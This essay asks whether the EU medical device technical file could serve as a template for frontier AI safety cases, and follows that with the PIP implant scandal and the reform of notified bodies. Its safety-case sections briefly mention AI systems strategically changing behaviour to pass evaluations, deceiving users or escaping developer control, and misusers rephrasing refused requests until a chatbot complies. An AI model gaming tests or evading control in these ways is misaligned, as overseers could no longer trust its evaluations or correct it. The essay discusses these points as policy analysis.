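# Could the EU medical device technical file serve as a template for frontier AI safety cases?

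## Technical files, safety cases and the question of a common format

A technical file is the set of documents that a manufacturer must compile to show that a medical device meets EU legal requirements. An annex to *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), lists the required contents under the title "technical documentation", from the description of the device to its test results. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical installations may need one before a regulator will license them, and developers of the most capable AI models have begun to take an interest in the method.

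Technical files and safety cases both let someone other than the maker judge whether a product should go into use. Frontier AI models lack the settled format that medical devices have. The device file is an appealing template because manufacturers already use it for products as different as contact lenses and pacemakers. Whether it could work for a frontier model's safety case depends first on how each kind of document works.

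### A file that answers a list

The manufacturer of a home digital thermometer, for example, names the product, states that it measures body temperature and says who is meant to use it. One of the Regulation's safety and performance requirements concerns the accuracy of measuring devices. The manufacturer has to name the method it used to show that the thermometer meets this requirement, name the technical standard it applied, and give a cross-reference to the exact document in the file that holds the results. It has to do the same for every other requirement that applies and explain why any requirement does not, for example because the thermometer contains no animal tissue.

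This format relies mainly on a list in which lawmakers set out, in general terms, what can go wrong with a device. The manufacturer answers point by point, so a reviewer can quickly spot a missing answer and compare one thermometer with another. The manufacturer must also weigh benefits against risks and analyse its test results critically. Nearly everything in the file depends on the device's intended purpose, which the manufacturer states early on.

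A product's intended purpose is the use its manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions and in promotional material. *AI Robotics in Healthcare Between the EU Medical Device Regulation*, a legal analysis, points out that the test is subjective, because the manufacturer's declared purpose determines whether a product counts as a medical device, whatever the product can do in practice. The manufacturer must also demonstrate conformity in light of that purpose. For example, the manufacturer of a thermometer for measuring fever has to show that it is accurate around body temperature, but not at much higher temperatures.

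### An argument that follows the hazards

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) traces safety cases to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where developers traditionally assured safety by following specific design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not push developers to think through the safety of the whole system. In a safety case, the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe and the developer has to argue otherwise. The developer must explain why the information provided is enough, so a collection of relevant information or a checklist of good practices does not meet the standard.

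Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts and sketch each for an imaginary AI model. The scope sets out the system and the conditions under which the argument holds. In the sketch, the model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), anyone with a free online account can use it, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. The scope also states when the case expires. The developer allows a margin for later improvements to the model and must write a new case once they exceed it. The objectives define "safe enough", which in the sketch means a probability below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The arguments break that objective down into smaller claims that together imply it is met. In the sketch, the central claim is that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tried. The evidence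 supports the smaller claims with results of capability tests, consultations with experts, reports from outside testers who attacked the system, and forecasts of how much users could improve it after release.

An observer would need about 30 million years of operation without an event to establish, by observation alone and with 95 per cent confidence, that its yearly probability is below one in ten million. The developer therefore has to argue from things it can test, such as whether the model can complete a given step of an attack, to a probability it cannot measure directly. The manufacturer of the thermometer, by contrast, can check its readings against a reference instrument in an afternoon.

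The argument also changes with the hazard. An "inability" argument, like the one in the sketch, fails as soon as a model becomes capable of the harm. The developer then needs a different argument, and Buhl and colleagues list the options: that control measures stop the model from causing harm, that the model reliably refrains from causing it, or that other AI systems have verified that it will not. Each needs different evidence, and in 2024 Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methods for producing it. The device file, by contrast, has the same headings for every product.

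Engineers often draw these arguments as diagrams. *Tool support for assurance case development* (2022) says this makes it easier to trace a claim to its evidence and to criticise it. Goal Structuring Notation, which the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) defines, shows claims as goals that branch into smaller goals until each ends in a piece of evidence. The other usual notation, Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, starts from statements that a reader can judge true or false and links them through arguments to the evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* warns that poor use of either technique can make an argument look more rigorous than it is, and that reviewers find it harder to notice what an argument leaves out than to check what it contains.

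A fixed list helps with that weakness, which is one reason to want the device format. Buhl and colleagues note that rules are usually public, that regulators can enforce them consistently, and that developers can often comply with them at lower cost. But rules go out of date, and they require the regulator to know which practices are adequate even though the developer knows more. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. On balance, Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases for frontier AI, because experts cannot yet specify what would make a model safe, but they also suggest that regulators turn successful practices into precise rules as the frontier moves on. A regulator could therefore combine the two approaches by prescribing a technical file and requiring a safety argument inside it.

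### What the documents for a frontier model must cover

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The same model may draft a contract, write software and answer a question about a rash. Developers release it for open-ended use, and other companies build products on it.

The safety documents for a frontier AI model must address two kinds of danger. One is misuse, such as using the model to help produce a biological weapon or break into computer systems. The other is harmful behaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its users or acting outside its developer's control. Both can harm people who never used the model. Stating the model's intended purpose does little to address either danger, because no developer intends them and saying so does not make them less likely.

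Testing a model for harmful behaviour is also difficult because, as Buhl and colleagues note, an AI system may strategically change its behaviour to pass an evaluation. Medical device testing largely relies on a device behaving the same way in use as it does in the test, as a thermometer does. A developer who cannot rely on this needs an extra argument that a good test result will hold after release.

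The two formats are most similar in how they handle scope. A safety case's scope, like a device's intended purpose, sets out the conditions that the safety claims cover. But the scope for a frontier model tends to be very broad, and Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every possible risk scenario individually. They suggest that developers could narrow the scope and write cases for particular applications, or that methods of risk assessment could improve until a broad scope becomes manageable. Narrowing the scope would make the safety case more like the device file, but it would leave general release without a safety case.

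### Proposals to borrow from medicine

Several authors have asked what AI regulators could learn from the regulation of medical products. Most look to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a government agency that authorises drugs and devices itself. In the EU, independent organisations called notified bodies certify all but the lowest-risk devices. The proposals therefore concern the use of pre-market evidence more than the layout of a European file.

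*Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, makes the fullest case for borrowing from medical device regulation. It draws on the literature and interviews with 20 experts, and concludes that foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build, are at least as complex as devices in Class III, the FDA's highest risk category. Their risks, it adds, may be just as severe. It recommends requiring approval before a model reaches the market, with the burden of proof on the developer and audits by third parties. Developers would also have to document their models and training data, and report incidents and near misses after release. But the paper warns that medical devices are not general purpose and that the FDA largely assesses them in narrow contexts, so its methods could miss unexpected capabilities and risks that spread across society.

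The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group, gives that limitation more weight. In its view, the FDA's approach translates best to finished applications, where a regulator can test whether a product is safe and effective for a known use. For foundation models, it considers identifying all possible harms in advance a potentially intractable problem. The two sides disagree about the level at which regulators should require approval, and each has a point. Testing is easier once the use is known, but someone who asks a general chatbot for help with a pathogen is not using a specialised application that a regulator could have reviewed. Requiring approval only for applications would therefore miss the gravest kind of misuse.

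*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines the approval regulation that such proposals would import, in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before it may proceed and uses the results to decide whether it may. Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA. Approval regulation requires an identifiable product. A drug molecule stays the same after approval, whereas further training, or new software around a model, can change the model's risks. The regulator also has to know roughly which harms to look for. Researchers have studied drug-induced liver damage for decades and can define it, measure it and estimate its probability. There is no comparable catalogue of harms for frontier AI, and some may be harms that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval is impossible, and they expect better testing methods to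 remove some of the obstacles.

Microsoft commissioned case studies from outside experts in eight fields. Aboy and Minssen wrote the one on medical devices, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*. They describe a two-stage system in which bench tests, performance standards and clinical studies establish a baseline before sale, and data from real use then inform compliance and improvements. Minssen, a law professor at the University of Copenhagen, discussed the drawbacks more explicitly in Microsoft Research's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation*. He said that high-risk devices can spend years in trials that cost millions of dollars, and that prescriptive requirements may not suit new kinds of product. He still thinks the prescriptive model is highly appropriate for high-risk devices, especially implanted or life-sustaining ones, and accepts demanding thresholds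 where the authorities have the money and staff to enforce them.

Microsoft Research's own summary, *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, leans towards flexibility. It concludes that strict testing before release gives strong assurance but can be slow to adapt, and that genome editing and nanoscience offer useful lessons because their risks become easier to assess once the technology has a particular use. Microsoft has an interest in flexibility, since it would bear some of the cost of a strict regime. But the AI Now Institute, which has no products to sell, also thinks that device-style testing works best on applications.

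### Headings, evidence and institutions

These proposals conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether the device file's headings transfer to frontier AI, whether the evidence under them does, and whether the institutions that make the file credible do.

The headings are the easiest part to copy. Risk management and surveillance after sale make sense for almost any product, but "intended purpose" is harder to apply to frontier AI. A developer could write "general assistance with text, images and code", which would complete the section but give the reviewer almost nothing to test against. The heading is difficult to apply even to AI products with a declared medical use. The UK government's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* (July 2026), which covers a programme for trying out the regulation of AI medical devices, says it is a critical and unresolved challenge to define,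 maintain and enforce the intended purpose of systems whose functions can change over time.

Even where a heading from the technical file fits AI, the evidence under it may not transfer. Device manufacturers support their claims with a clinical evaluation, the planned collection and appraisal of clinical data. Chad Atalla, a Microsoft scientist, said on the Microsoft Research podcast that evaluators of general-purpose systems do not know exactly what task the system is supposed to perform. The field also has no equivalent of a Phase 3 trial, the large and expensive study in which a drug company tests whether its product works. Evaluators mostly rely on proxies, inferring from a behaviour in a test that harm would follow in the world. Medicine also uses proxies, such as tumour size in place of survival, but researchers can eventually check them against what happened to patients. There are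 no such outcomes for an AI-assisted biological attack.

How far outsiders can rely on any of this depends on institutions. Carpenter argued on the same podcast that without the FDA's power to keep a drug off the market, companies would run fewer randomised trials and the evidence would probably be less rigorous. That power has limits. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved by the FDA in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies five years later. Banks face closer supervision, with more than 60,000 examiners in American government agencies as of 2022, and Carpenter and Ezell found nothing similar for frontier AI developers. Even if a developer copied every heading and put sound evidence under each, outsiders would still have to take its word unless somebody independent could inspect the file and refuse the product.

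## The EU medical device file, item by item

*Regulation (EU) 2017/745, Annex II* (2017) organizes the device file under six headings. This section illustrates each heading with an invented product, an app that a company wants to sell for use in cancer wards. A nurse types in a patient's weight, and the app calculates the patient's dose of a particular drug in milligrams.

### Description, instructions and manufacture

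The first heading is the device description and specification. The company names the app and states its intended purpose, its users, and which patients it is and isn't for. It explains how the app works and what is new about it, lists every version on sale and justifies the app's risk class. It also describes earlier generations of the app and similar devices from other companies. These details define what the reviewer is assessing, and test results mean little unless the reader knows which version the company tested and for which patients.

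The MDCG, a committee of EU member states, says in its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised June 2025) that the intended purpose must cover every function that serves a medical purpose, because an ambiguous statement can put the software in the wrong risk class. If the company wrote "helps with chemotherapy", nobody could test the claim. If it instead wrote "calculates the dose of drug X for adults weighing 40 to 180 kilograms, for use by oncology nurses in hospitals", a tester would know which weights to try and which users to recruit.

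The second heading, information supplied by the manufacturer, contains the complete labels and instructions for use, in the languages of the countries where the company plans to sell. Most users see no other part of the file, so any limit on safe use has to appear here. The European Union also requires manufacturers to use limitations, precautions or warnings to tell users about residual risks, which are the risks that remain after all protective measures. The app's instructions would say that it works in kilograms and only for adults.

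Under the third heading, design and manufacturing information, the company explains the design stages, describes how it makes the product and how it validated that process, and identifies every site involved, including suppliers' sites. The reviewer needs this to judge whether the units on sale match the one the company tested. That depends on steps such as moulding and sterilisation for a physical device, and on how the company built, archived and delivered the released version for an app.

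BSI, a notified body, sets out what it expects from manufacturers in its 51-page guide, *MDR Documentation Submission* (2026). BSI wants a history of major design changes and a map of past tests, so that its reviewers can tell which results still hold for the current version of the device. A developer who continues to train an AI model after testing it would need the same kind of map.

### The requirements checklist

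The fourth heading, general safety and performance requirements, refers to Annex I of the Regulation, which has 23 numbered sections, many with several parts. The first nine are general requirements, including risk management and the balance of benefit and risk. The next thirteen cover design and manufacture, from toxic substances to software, and the last covers labels and instructions. The wording is broad. For example, software must perform reliably "in line with" its intended use, and the manufacturer has to work out what that means for its product.

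BSI recommends that manufacturers answer in a table, with a row for each requirement. One completed row for the dose app, turned on its side to fit the page, might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Annex I, Section 17.1, first sentence: the software gives repeatable and reliable results and performs in line with its intended use |
| Does it apply? | Yes, the product is software |
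| Method | Compare the app's doses for 5,000 test patients with doses that two pharmacists worked out separately; repeat on every supported phone |
| Standard | EN 62304 (software life cycle), applied in full |
| Evidence | System test report STR-07, version 3, section 4.2; Part F of the file, pages 212–240 |

BSI does not accept "Not Applicable" without an explanation. For the rules on infection, for example, the company would write that the app has no physical part that could touch a patient. BSI also objects to references to a whole section of the file, such as "Design Verification Testing", because the reviewer then has to search for the relevant report.

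Many of the standards in such tables are harmonised standards, which the European Commission has recognised for use with the Regulation. Complying with them is one way to show that a device meets the legal requirements. A manufacturer may use another method, but BSI then expects a justification, an analysis of any gaps and a conclusion on whether those gaps are acceptable. Standards also change, and a manufacturer that tested against an older version has to compare it with the current one. In June 2026, for example, the Commission added or amended entries in its list on subjects such as biological evaluation and electrical equipment, according to DQS's *Updated EU harmonised standards under MDR*.

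### Risk management under ISO 14971

Under the fifth heading, benefit-risk analysis and risk management, the manufacturer reports which risks it found, what it did about them and why the device's benefits justify the risks that remain. Annex I requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. Most manufacturers follow ISO 14971, an international standard for managing the risks of medical devices.

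ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. General AI standards define it more loosely, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. A draft ISO guide made available by the Slovenian standards institute, SIST (2026), describes the looser definition as useful for business risk. The difference matters for a safety document because a company can still meet its objectives after an event that injures someone else.

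The process begins with a plan, in which the manufacturer assigns responsibilities and decides how much risk it will accept. The manufacturer then describes the intended use and the reasonably foreseeable misuse. ISO 14971 defines such misuse as use the manufacturer did not intend but which can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". It can be deliberate or accidental. A nurse might knowingly use the adult app for a child because the ward has nothing else, or might type a weight in pounds by mistake.

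Next the manufacturer identifies hazards, which are potential sources of harm, and hazardous situations, in which somebody is exposed to a hazard. For the app, the hazard is an excessive dose, and the hazardous situation is a patient receiving it. The manufacturer estimates the probability and severity of the resulting harm and compares them with the limits in its plan.

If a risk is too high, the manufacturer adds controls in the order the European Union prescribes. It first tries to make the design safer, then adds protective measures such as alarms for any remaining risk, and uses warnings and training last. The manufacturer verifies that each control works, checks whether it has introduced a new hazard, and evaluates the residual risk. If the residual risk is still above the limit and no further control is practicable, the manufacturer can assess whether the device's benefits outweigh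 that risk.

After dealing with the risks one by one, the manufacturer judges them together and reviews the whole process before releasing the device. It then collects information from production and use. If this information shows that a risk estimate was wrong, the manufacturer may have to return to an earlier step.

### A dose error in numbers

Manufacturers who follow ISO 14971 often split the probability of harm in two. P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm:

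Probability of harm = P1 × P2

Suppose a patient weighs 70 kilograms, which is 154 pounds, and the nurse types 154. The app treats the number as kilograms and calculates 2.2 times the correct dose. It accepts the entry because 154 is within its permitted range. The company estimates that a patient receives such an overdose in one calculation in 2,000, and that one overdose in 20 causes serious harm. Its risk management plan allows serious harm in at most one calculation in 500,000.

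The company therefore adds a check. The app looks up the last weight in the patient's record. If the new weight differs by more than 20 per cent, the app blocks the calculation until a second nurse has weighed the patient again. The check cannot help the 4 per cent of patients who have no earlier weight on record. If it works for everybody else, P1 falls from 1 in 2,000 to 4 per cent of that, or 1 in 50,000.

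| | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| P1, overdose reaches a patient | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| P2, overdose causes serious harm | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| P1 × P2, serious harm per calculation | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected cases a year, at 100,000 calculations | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The risk is now within the company's limit, but EU law still requires the company to reduce it as far as possible. It would have to consider, for instance, whether the app could take the weight directly from the ward's scales. It would also have to assess the new risk that a patient whose weight really has changed waits longer for treatment.

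I would expect a good reviewer to question the 4 per cent.

Patients with no earlier weight are new to the hospital, and a nurse may be more likely to copy their weight from a relative's note or a foreign referral letter. If pound errors are three times as common among new patients as on average, the risk after the check is three in a million, above the limit of two in a million. Direct testing would be slow, because the company would have to observe about 150,000 calculations without a single such overdose to confirm a P1 of 1 in 50,000 with 95 per cent confidence.

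The calculation also assumes that the check does not make nurses type pounds more often, which is reasonable for accidents. Criminals who ask a chatbot for help with a cyberattack are behaving predictably, so ISO's definition of foreseeable misuse arguably covers them too. But they can rephrase a refused request until it works. P1 then depends on their skill and patience as well as on the safeguard, so the developer cannot treat it as a fixed error rate.

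### What the machine learning guidance covers

In June 2026, ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2 (ISO, 2026), a guide to applying ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning. It keeps the existing process and adds guidance on risks specific to machine learning, such as biased data or a model that fits its training data too closely and fails on new patients.

Under the final draft from SIST, manufacturers should set a model's acceptance criteria at the start of development, because test results could otherwise influence the choice of criteria. They should also keep training and test data separate, and include people on the risk team who understand machine learning, software validation, usability and the clinical setting. None of this depends on the product being medical, and a frontier developer could adopt the rule on acceptance criteria unchanged.

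NSF, a testing and certification organisation, reviews the published guide in *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) and praises its 15-row table of hazards, harms and possible controls. NSF also welcomes the guide's attention to autonomy and to changes after sale. Manufacturers now need to plan when to retrain a model and when to return to an earlier version. NSF's main complaint is that the guide lacks numbers. For example, the guide mentions drift, in which a model's performance changes over time, but does not develop thresholds for detecting it.

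The guide does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. The summary of the draft that ISO (2025) put to a vote in August 2025 did not mention this exclusion. NSF finds the exclusion contradictory, since language models meet the guide's own definition of machine learning, and expects that manufacturers of hybrid products will have to decide for themselves where it applies. NSF also notes that the guide assumes models with a limited range of outputs, definable right answers and inputs that do not vary too much. Software that labels a mole as benign or suspicious fits that description far better than a chatbot. A manufacturer who builds a device on a language model can still follow ISO 14971, but has to do so without this guide.

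### Test results and clinical data

The sixth heading is product verification and validation. Verification means checking whether the product meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it meets its users' needs. The dose app passes verification if it multiplies correctly, but it could still fail validation if nurses in a realistic ward keep entering weights in pounds.

The company must supply the results of all its tests with a critical analysis, and describe each test's design, full protocol and method of data analysis. For software, the European Union expects testing both in-house and in a simulated or actual user environment before final release, covering every hardware configuration and operating system the manufacturer names. If the company has done no new testing, it must explain why, for example because an earlier version used identical materials and passed. This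 section of the file also includes the clinical evaluation report and the plan for following up clinical results after sale. Extra rules apply to particular products, such as sterile devices and devices containing animal tissue.

BSI adds detail that the law leaves out. Test documents should state the expected outcome and the criteria for passing, and the manufacturer should record and justify any failures. The manufacturer should also list every known fault in the released software, with its severity and the reason release is still acceptable. AI developers could adopt this list with little change, although "fault" is harder to define for a model without a complete specification of correct behaviour.

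### Risk classes and depth of review

The EU sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Every manufacturer compiles a technical file, but the device's class determines how closely anyone else reads it before sale. For most class I devices, the manufacturer checks its own file. For classes IIa and IIb, a notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system and reads the files of a representative sample of devices. It reads the file of every device in class III, and does the same for some class IIb implants. A Commission regulation that took effect on 19 July 2026 exempted more of these implants, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados.

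Rule 11 of the Regulation governs most medical software. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Bristows' *Deciphering Rule 11* cites official guidance that the rule mirrors an international scheme based on the patient's condition and the importance of the information to the decision. The dose app would probably be in class III. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, gives a similar app for cancer drugs as an example of software that moved from class I under the old rules to class III.

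The company's check on body weight makes serious harm 25 times less likely but does not lower the device's class, because Rule 11 is based on how severe the harm could be. This approach would suit frontier AI, because developers can describe the worst outcomes more easily than they can estimate how likely those outcomes are. But the class also depends on the intended purpose. The European Union does not count general-purpose software as a medical device, even when somebody uses it in a hospital, so a chatbot sold for general use needs no device file even if many doctors consult it.

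### What a real file looks like

BSI asks manufacturers to divide the submission into as many as eleven parts, preferably one searchable, bookmarked PDF for each. For the dose app, the software documents alone would include a development plan, a requirements specification, an architecture diagram, test scripts and logs, and a list of third-party components. BSI also wants a clause-by-clause checklist for EN 62304 and evidence that the people who wrote the clinical evaluation are qualified.

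For a device that uses machine learning, the manufacturer also describes where its data came from, how it cleaned and labelled them, and how it made sure the labellers were competent. It records the training method and what would trigger retraining. It also considers whether the model's predictions could change what users do and so distort the data for later versions. These are sensible questions for a frontier developer too, but they are much easier to answer about a few thousand labelled scans than about text from a large part of the internet.

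In BSI's experience, the two most common reasons for delay are missing information and information that is in the file but hard to find. A standard set of headings helps with both, but it does not help a reviewer decide whether the information is convincing.

### Argument and inventory

Much of the file is an inventory of items such as product codes, labels, supplier addresses and certificates. These must be present, correct and consistent with one another, and a reviewer can check them without following an argument.

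The file also contains more argument than a reader might expect from its format. The manufacturer has to explain why a requirement does not apply, why it departed from a standard, why an old test still covers a new version and why its sample was large enough. If it relies on clinical data from a comparable device, it has to discuss how every difference between the two devices could affect patients. A reviewer can reject any of these arguments, but each one defends only a single row or test.

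The benefit-risk conclusion is the main exception. In the risk management report, the manufacturer has to argue that the overall residual risk is acceptable and that the benefits outweigh it. This conclusion is the closest equivalent to the top claim of a safety case. It is easier to defend for a device, because the patient who bears the risk usually also receives the benefit. A frontier model may benefit its users while its worst harms fall on people who have never used it.

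Annex II does not require a single explanation of how all the evidence leads to that conclusion. BSI suggests a table that links design requirements to intended use and risks, but a link shows only that a test is relevant to a risk, not that the test is sufficient. For example, because the testers typed every weight in kilograms, the dose app could match the pharmacists' answers for all 5,000 test patients even if nobody at the company had considered that users might enter pounds. The app's row in the table would be complete, but the overdose would still happen. Only the risk analysis could reveal the error, and only if somebody had thought of it.

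Device manufacturers can leave part of the argument out of the file because standards supply it. A company whose device passes an established electrical safety test does not have to prove from scratch that the test is a good guide to the risk of electric shock, because the experts who wrote the standard have already considered that. Frontier developers have few comparable standards for showing that a model will not help with a biological attack or evade its developer's control. If they used the device checklist, they would have to write "other solution" in place of a standard in many of the most important rows, and then justify that solution themselves.

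## Who checks the file: notified bodies from the PIP implants to the 2026 reform

A technical file can be complete and still describe a different product from the one on sale. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants containing a silicone gel that did not appear in its file. A notified body had certified the company and audited it regularly without noticing the different gel. The scandal added to the pressure for stricter rules on notified bodies. The MDR introduced such rules, and a reform now before the European Parliament would relax some of them.

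### What the auditors saw

PIP's file named a gel from NuSil, a supplier of medical-grade silicone. In 2003 the EU moved breast implants into class III, so a notified body had to examine the file as well as the company's quality management system. PIP had chosen TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, as its notified body.

*Situation update on checking procedures* (2012), from the French health products agency ANSM (formerly Afssaps), lists 13 audits by TÜV Rheinland between October 1996 and January 2010, most of them lasting two or three days. Every conclusion listed is favourable, including that of the last audit, which ended seven weeks before French inspectors uncovered the fraud.

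The audits covered PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures and whether staff followed them. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), TÜV Rheinland announced all its visits between 1998 and 2008 in advance, and in that period never consulted PIP's business records or ordered a check of the implants. An auditor could therefore read a procedure for filling implants with NuSil gel, and records of staff following it, without learning what was in the implants.

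The French agency missed the fraud too. Its inspectors visited in June 2001 and saw only NuSil gel in the shells and the filling. PIP had mixed the gel's two components at 2.7 to 1 instead of 3 to 1 in one batch, and in its reply the company suggested a weighing error. The agency had the batch withdrawn, accepted PIP's corrections and did not inspect the company again until 2010. In 2009 the agency had the equivalent of five full-time inspectors for several thousand device companies, and it left routine checks to TÜV Rheinland.

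Other regulators had doubts about PIP. ANSM records that in August 2001 the Australian authority told the French agency it suspected a problem with PIP's quality system. A month later, PIP described its American business to the French agency without mentioning that the FDA had inspected the company in 2000 and sent it a warning letter.

### How the fraud came to light

French doctors and hospitals sent the agency 8 reports about PIP's silicone implants in 2007, 34 in 2008 and 41 in 2009. Most of the reports were about ruptures. A surgeon in Marseille repeatedly reported cases and asked what was wrong with the implants. He emailed the agency in November 2008 and received an answer in March 2010.

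PIP did not stand out in the agency's statistics. By the end of 2009, doctors and hospitals had reported ruptures in 0.11 per cent of the PIP silicone implants sold, compared with 0.12 per cent for another manufacturer, Sebbin. PIP itself had reported about 370 additional ruptures, nearly five times as many as doctors and hospitals had, but the agency attributed this to over-reporting and left them out of its comparison. After the scandal broke, the agency learned of another 85 ruptures from 2009 or earlier. If doctors had reported them promptly, PIP's rate would have been more than twice as high.

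In November 2009 an expert who advised the agency forwarded photographs of containers of a raw material that did not come from NuSil. One label carried PIP's name. The agency's inspectors still did not suspect fraud when they arranged a March 2010 visit to find out why the implants were rupturing, and they gave PIP five days' notice. The lead inspector received a photograph of the containers only the day before the visit. *The great French breast implant scandal* (Sage, Huet and Rosnoblet, 2012) reports that the inspectors found six discarded containers of Silopren, a liquid silicone for industrial use, at the factory. The agency suspended the implants at the end of March, and TÜV Rheinland's certificates ended on 6 April.

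ANSM (2013) estimates that 30,000 women in France had PIP silicone implants by then. Mediapart, a French news site, gives an estimate of 300,000 women in 65 countries. Laboratory tests showed that the gel varied from batch to batch and could irritate tissue. French cancer experts found no evidence that it caused additional cancers, but ministers wanted surgeons to offer removal to every woman with the implants, even those without symptoms.

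ANSM's *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company* (2012) expresses doubt that even a surprise inspection would have exposed the fraud, because it was so elaborate. The agency was judging its own record, and its recommendations are more optimistic. It wanted more unannounced inspections, with inspectors comparing the raw materials a company had bought with the products it had made. For example, a factory that makes 10,000 implants of 300 grams each needs about three tonnes of gel. If its invoices show only one tonne of the approved gel, something else went into most of the implants. Inspectors can check for forged invoices by asking the supplier for its sales records.

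### A duty to act on evidence

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that its auditors would have discovered the unapproved silicone if they had looked at delivery notes and invoices. A German appeal court rejected her claim. It held that a notified body certifies products for the market and does not act to protect patients. It also held that announced visits were enough as long as nobody suspected anything.

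Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the directive in force before the MDR had required. In February 2017 the EU judges ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. The directive allowed them to do these things and left them some discretion over when. But if a notified body saw signs that a device might not comply, it had to take all necessary steps, because otherwise its duty to withdraw unjustified certificates would mean nothing. The judges also said, contrary to the appeal court, that the purpose of the procedure was to protect the people who receive the device.

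They left it to national law whether a patient could claim damages from a notified body, and national courts had already disagreed. According to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had deceived it, while German courts had rejected every such claim until then.

A duty that depends on evidence offers little protection against a company that hides the evidence. In the PIP case, much of the evidence, including the surgeon's letters and the photographs, also went to the French agency rather than to the notified body, TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland did not forward its annual reports to the agency.

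### What the MDR changed

The MDR includes several measures that the French authorities had proposed after the scandal. National authorities still designate notified bodies, but experts from the Commission and other member states now help assess each applicant. Notified bodies must audit manufacturers at least once a year and visit unannounced at least once every five years. They must also test samples from the production line or the market against the technical file. A lead auditor generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

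For class III devices, auditors must test the materials essential to the device's integrity. Where appropriate, they also check that the quantities of material a company bought or produced match the number of finished devices. This check would probably have exposed PIP, unless the company had also falsified its purchase records convincingly.

Reviewers also examine the file itself more closely. The MDR requires stronger clinical evidence, and for certain high-risk devices a panel of outside experts gives an opinion on the notified body's assessment of that evidence. The manufacturer still chooses and pays its notified body, so a strict reviewer risks losing customers to a lenient one. EU law relies on oversight by the authorities to counter this incentive to be lenient.

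### The cost of closer review

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) draws on an evaluation of the MDR and its sister regulation for diagnostic tests. The evaluation found that the stricter rules were making devices safer, but at high and often disproportionate cost. It describes certification as slow and unpredictable, partly because notified bodies apply the rules differently and manufacturers submit incomplete clinical evidence.

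Few notified bodies had qualified when the MDR took effect in May 2021, and manufacturers were badly prepared. The EU feared that important devices would disappear from the market, so it gave manufacturers longer to replace certificates from the old system. Some devices can now stay on sale under those certificates until the end of 2028. By December 2025 there were 51 notified bodies for the MDR, in an industry of more than 38,000 companies, about 90 per cent of them small or medium-sized.

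The evaluation found that certain devices had become harder for patients to obtain, especially innovative products and those for small groups of patients. A patient who cannot get a device because its manufacturer gave up on certification may be worse off than one whose device had a lighter review.

The Commission estimates that its changes to the two regulations would save more than €3 billion a year, or just under 2 per cent of the value of the European market. It did not carry out an impact assessment, saying that its measures had no viable alternatives and that time was short. Its explanatory memorandum gives no comparable figure for any harm that fewer checks might cause.

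### The reform and its critics

The main changes for notified bodies would be:

| | MDR today | December 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Valid for up to five years | No fixed limit; periodic reviews according to risk |
| Regular audits | At least once a year | Every two years where there are no safety issues; remote audits possible |
| Unannounced audits | At least once every five years | Only for cause |
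| Files in classes IIa and IIb before certification | A representative sample | One device for a group, a category or the manufacturer's whole range |
| The same files after certification | Further samples during surveillance | No routine review |
| Oversight of notified bodies | Full reassessment every five years | No full reassessment; joint European teams take part in monitoring at least every two years |

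The proposal would also lower the risk class of some software, accept a wider range of clinical data and reduce how often manufacturers must update their safety reports. The Commission could set the level and structure of notified bodies' fees, and small manufacturers would pay less. Fixed fees might give manufacturers less reason to shop around, but they could still choose the notified body they expected to be most lenient.

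Manufacturers of simple, well-established devices have a good case for fewer reviews. A notified body that has read one file for a family of similar bandages may learn little from reading a second. The change to the rules on unannounced audits is harder to defend. At PIP, the photographs of November 2009 would have justified a surprise visit, but by then many women already had the implants. A random visit can find a problem before anyone outside the company suspects it. One visit every five years probably also adds little to the cost of certification.

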